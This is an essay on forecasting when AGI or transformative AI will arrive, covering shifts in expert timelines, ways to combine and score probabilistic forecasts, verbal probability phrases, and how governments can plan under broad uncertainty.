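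The forecasts had moved later, though by less than the headlines suggested. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, reversing roughly half of each shift, mainly because AI had got better at coding faster than the two forecasters expected.

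Lifland concedes that the team had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Some readers think a cautious team would have set the story in 2029 or 2030, because people will dismiss the whole argument once 2027 passes quietly. Others answer that warning about an early date is prudent even if it is less than 50% likely. This second view seems right for a scenario, but the probability then has to appear with the date, and the title gives only the date.

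### Whether disagreement is a good enough reason

Disagreement between experts can make the future look more uncertain than it is. Amodei's date of 2027 and Erdil's of 2045 are for different abilities, so they would differ somewhat even if the two men agreed about everything. Similarly, changing the wording of a survey question can move AI researchers' answers by decades. Before treating a spread of dates as a measure of uncertainty, one has to check that they refer to the same event.

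Agreement among forecasters, on the other hand, can make the future look too certain. In 1939 most physicists thought that if anyone built an atomic bomb, the next generation would do it, so a forecaster who measured uncertainty by disagreement would have had little reason to include 1945 in the range of plausible dates. Forecasters also read one another's forecasts. If each of them moves towards the average, the spread shrinks even though nobody has learned anything about AI, and later readers will think the evidence is stronger than it is. Some forecasters therefore publish figures close to the ones they would give if they ignored everyone else.

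The better argument for a broad forecast is that the evidence is weak, which Ord says too. One sign of this weakness is that careful people's forecasts have moved a long way. By Lifland's reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and about 2050 in early 2020. In November 2020 he gave even odds that the point of no return would come by 2030, and by the end of 2022 his median for AGI was 2027. The first two figures are inferences from what he said about 2040, and the point of no return isn't quite the same event as AGI. Still, his median moved by decades in a few years, so he needed a very wide interval at the start. The podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) recalls a smaller shift in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* He made a video about why experts' timelines had grown longer, and by the time he published it they were shrinking again.

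A forecaster might answer that she has studied the arguments and most of the people who disagree with her have not. That would be a reason to give their views less weight, but it is hard to know how much less. Nobody has a record of correct AGI forecasts, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to their views about the long run.

Whether a broad forecast is precise enough to be useful depends on the decision. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on emergency plans that would save $20 billion if transformative AI arrived within five years. The plans are worth their cost if the chance is above 5%. Ord puts it at about 20% and Kokotajlo much higher, so the government doesn't have to find out which of them is right. It would have to judge between forecasts only if credible figures fell on both sides of 5%, such as 2% from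 one adviser and 40% from another.

The event that Ord forecasts has a different weakness, because no one could say for certain when it had happened. People might argue for years about whether an AI system was able to take over the world. Ord accepts this and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from below and plan for it, but once they are in the mist they can't say exactly where it began. He doubts that a precise test would be better. Forecasters who try to date the automation of 99% of remote jobs end up arguing about the last 1%, some of which may stay with people for legal reasons, and they still have to work out how that date relates to the danger. A vague event is therefore tolerable for planning, but a forecaster who wants others to check her work also needs to forecast a few precise events.

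### Mixing forecasts that disagree

The simplest way to combine two forecasts of the same event is to average their probabilities for each date. Suppose Dana gives a 60% chance that AI reaches level 9 by the end of 2035 and a 90% chance by the end of 2051, and Erik gives 10% and 40% for the same dates. The combined forecast is 35% by the end of 2035 and 65% by the end of 2051.

| | By 2035 | 2036–2051 | After 2051, or never |
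|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Erik | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Equal mix | 35% | 30% | 35% |

The mix gives a 65% chance by 2051. It also shows that Dana and Erik agree about the years from 2036 to 2051 and disagree only about earlier and later years.

Averaging forecasters' dates would be a mistake. If one person is fairly sure of 2030 and another of 2070, the average is 2050, which both consider unlikely. Averaging their probabilities keeps both possibilities in the forecast. If the forecasts are weighted equally, the variance (the usual measure of spread) of the combined forecast is the average of the individual variances, which reflects each person's own doubt, plus the variance of the individual means, which reflects the disagreement between them. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the two parts were about equal.

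The weights need not be equal. Someone who trusts Dana twice as much as Erik gets a 43% chance by 2035 and 73% by 2051. The weights should also change as time passes. Erik gave a 90% chance that AI would not reach level 9 by the end of 2035, and Dana gave 40%. If AI has not reached level 9 by then, equal weights become 69% for Erik and 31% for Dana, and the chance of reaching it by the end of 2051 falls from 65% to 46%.

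Researchers already allow for the chance that their forecasting models are wrong. In Epoch AI's review of older timeline models, staff weighted each model by how trustworthy they thought it was. The AI Futures Project combines three methods of forecasting when an automated coder will arrive, and its forecasters then adjust for the chance that the whole model is wrong. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for problems that nobody has thought of. Lifland made a similar adjustment in 2025, when the team's earlier model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. He forecast 2030, which he now thinks was the better date.

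### Scoring a date

A good scoring rule penalises forecasts that are too broad, even though a broad forecast can seem like a way to avoid ever being wrong. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If AI reaches level 9 in 2044, a forecaster who gave that year 2% scores ln 0.02, or −3.91, while one who gave it 0.5% scores −5.30. The difference is 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, because the better forecast gave 2044 four times the probability.

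Under this rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 60% chance. If she reports 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or −0.67. It falls to −0.98 if she exaggerates and reports 90%, and to −0.69 if she hedges and reports 50%.

The rule also shows when a narrow forecast is worth the risk. A cautious forecaster might give 2% to every year from 2027 to 2071 and 10% to anything later. A bold one might give 18% to each year from 2028 to 2032, 0.2% to each of the other years up to 2071, and 2% to anything later. The bold forecaster scores 2.20 more than the cautious one if the event comes in 2030, and 2.30 less if it comes in 2045. So the bold forecast is a good idea only for someone who thinks the event has a better than about even chance of coming between 2028 and 2032. A forecaster who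 gives zero probability to a date or to "never" risks the worst possible score, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

A single event can't show who is the better forecaster, since anyone can be lucky once. We can partly score a forecast of a date before 2051. If level 9 has not arrived by the end of 2035, Erik scores ln 0.9, or −0.11, for that period, and Dana scores ln 0.4, or −0.92.

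Predictions about nearer events help even more. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 in a form that could turn out false. The author thinks the restated prediction is about 6% likely to come true. He gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had also predicted earlier milestones. Outsiders could then have started scoring the prediction within months.

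### Numbers for words

Many people would rather say that something is "likely" or "a real possibility" than give a percentage, but different people can take these phrases to mean very different odds. In 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, an analyst at the CIA, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". An official asked Kent what odds he meant, and was surprised to hear 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

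In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed range.

| Phrase | Range |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

Fixed ranges are a big improvement on letting each person decide what a phrase means, but these ranges suit AI forecasts badly. They have no phrase for a 15% chance, which is about where many estimates of the worst outcomes fall. Although accurate, the phrases in the lower rows also encourage people to ignore those chances. Fermi's 10% for a chain reaction would count as "almost certainly not", and the 35% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave to level 9 by 2040 would count as "probably not".

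If a friend asks when it will happen, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This answer is short and easy to remember, but it claims too much about what forecasters believe, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts don't give AGI even odds until the late 2050s. Another option is to give the years by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. American universities report admission test scores in a similar way, by publishing the range for the middle half of their students, and teenagers seem able to understand it.

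### Whether to give a number at all

Sarma and colleagues list several reasons to distrust any such number. No forecast of AGI has resolved, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. An analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, or from predictions that had already failed. Skill at answering precise, short-term questions may not carry over to vague, long-term ones. Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates as a fairly robust signal for decision-makers, and predictions of particular years as not robust at all.

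Some researchers go further and reject the question. AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others, so there may be no single scale on which it approaches AGI. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or still lack the hardest part. Sarma and colleagues add that the field resembles what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn described as the stage before a science has a shared framework, when people don't yet agree on what would count as evidence. If so, more data may not settle the dispute.

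These objections are serious, and Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same kind against estimates of extinction risk. But most are reasons not to trust a number, and someone who refuses to give one will still use a word such as "unlikely", which has the same faults and is harder to check. The objection that AGI isn't a single threshold is a good reason to forecast several narrower abilities as well. It is weaker if AGI means doing every task as well as an expert, since uneven progress could still eventually reach that level.

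A bare percentage doesn't show how much new information could change it. A person may give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and give one of two boxers she has never heard of a 50% chance of winning. Learning more about the coin is unlikely to change her estimate, but watching the boxers for ten minutes might move her estimate for that fight to 80%. Forecasts about 2051 are like the one about the boxers. A forecaster can show this by rounding her figures and saying how far she expects them to move after another week of work or another year of events.

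### A model statement

A useful forecast must separate when AI might gain an ability from how large the effects might be. The example below uses invented numbers and covers both, along with the forecast's assumptions.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The event | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, in the judgement of most members of a named panel |
| The date | 10% by 2029, 25% by 2033, 50% by 2042, 58% by 2051, 75% by 2080; 15% never |
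| The size | If the event happens by 2051, a 60% chance that AI has reached level 9 by then; if it doesn't, 15% |
| The assumption | No government or treaty holds AI back for long |
| What would change it | Whether AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own by the end of 2030 |

Combining the estimates for the date and the size gives about a 41% chance of change on the scale of nuclear weapons by 2051 (0.58 × 60% + 0.42 × 15%). The 15% covers cases in which a few abilities are enough to cause such change, for example through a new weapon. Readers who agree about the technology but expect slower effects can use their own figure for the size without changing the rest.

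The assumption should be stated on its own line because forecasters often haven't decided what they are assuming. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had never been clear about its own assumption. Its published material implied that its dates accounted for possible government action, but some of its forecasters were ignoring that possibility. It now bases its dates on the assumption that companies go as fast as the technology allows. This explains how the group can expect superintelligence fairly soon and also campaign, as Axios reported, to delay it until 2040.

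To drop the assumption, the forecaster needs to estimate how likely it is to fail and how likely the outcome would be if it did. Suppose she sees a 20% chance of a long, deliberate slowdown, and thinks level 9 by 2051 would then be only 20% likely. Her overall figure is 0.8 × 41% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 37%.

Forecasts can also affect what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. Forecasts of early AGI may likewise attract money that brings it closer, or frighten governments into slowing it down. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a forecaster can do little more than state what she has assumed about them.

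In the last row of the table, she commits to revising her forecast after the software test. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will pass it by the end of 2030. If it passes, she will raise her 58% to 63%, and if it fails, she will lower it to 38%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures must average to her present one, and they do, since 0.8 × 63% + 0.2 × 38% is 58%. Failure would change her forecast by 20 points and success by only 5, because failure would surprise her more.

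### Planning without a date

Ord warns officials against two ways of misusing a broad forecast. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. He imagines a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting within a year but carries on as usual because the experts also think it may not erupt. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which will probably happen only once the events have started.

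He recommends hedging towards early dates, which means preparing for them somewhat more than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least ready then. In his view, governments, universities and charities do far too little of this. The people who already work on AI risk may do too much, and some of them seem to be betting on an early date.

Some of those people reply, reasonably, that work aimed at early dates achieves more because fewer people are doing it, the situation is easier to foresee and the danger is greater. They also find that this work usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas plans for a late arrival are often worthless if AI comes early. Ord agrees that work done now has a real advantage because so few people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the dates.

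Ord argues that slow projects can still be worth doing. A book takes about five years to have an effect, counting the time to write, publish and spread it. With a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so it only has to be 1.25 times as good as the best quick alternative. For someone who puts that chance at one in two, it has to be twice as good, but projects often differ by more than that. New research fields and organisations can grow for decades, and Giving What We Can, a charitable pledge that Ord co-founded in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

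People may avoid such projects because they would feel foolish if AI made years of work pointless. But a choice can be right and still turn out badly. Different people can also prepare for different dates, so no one person has to prepare for all of them.

Plans for later dates should also depend less on the world staying as it is in 2026. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. By 2035 there may be different leading companies, a stronger Chinese chip industry and far more public anger about lost jobs. This is a reason to avoid tailoring a long project to whoever is in charge today, and a stronger reason if the project runs to 2051.

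Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments spend less effort on estimating the odds and more on preparing for a range of scenarios. The advice is sensible and fairly close to Ord's, but a finance ministry deciding how to divide a budget among plausible scenarios still has to use probabilities, however rough. The researchers also used language models to write drafts, from which they had to remove outdated facts and references to papers that didn't exist.

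They do offer two ideas that make forecasts more useful to officials. The first is to ask conditional questions. A minister learns little from a 20% chance of some event unless she also knows how the figure would change if she acted. The second is to base each policy on the evidence most relevant to it. Safety measures should be based on what AI systems can do, while help for workers can wait for signs in the job market.

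Governments would also agree in advance on triggers for reviewing their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. In May 2026, the best model METR had tested could complete tasks of at least two working days about half the time, and Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the company's research and development that August. Neither measure exactly matches its trigger, but if recent trends continue, both triggers could be met within a year or two, and governments would need to have their responses ready by then.
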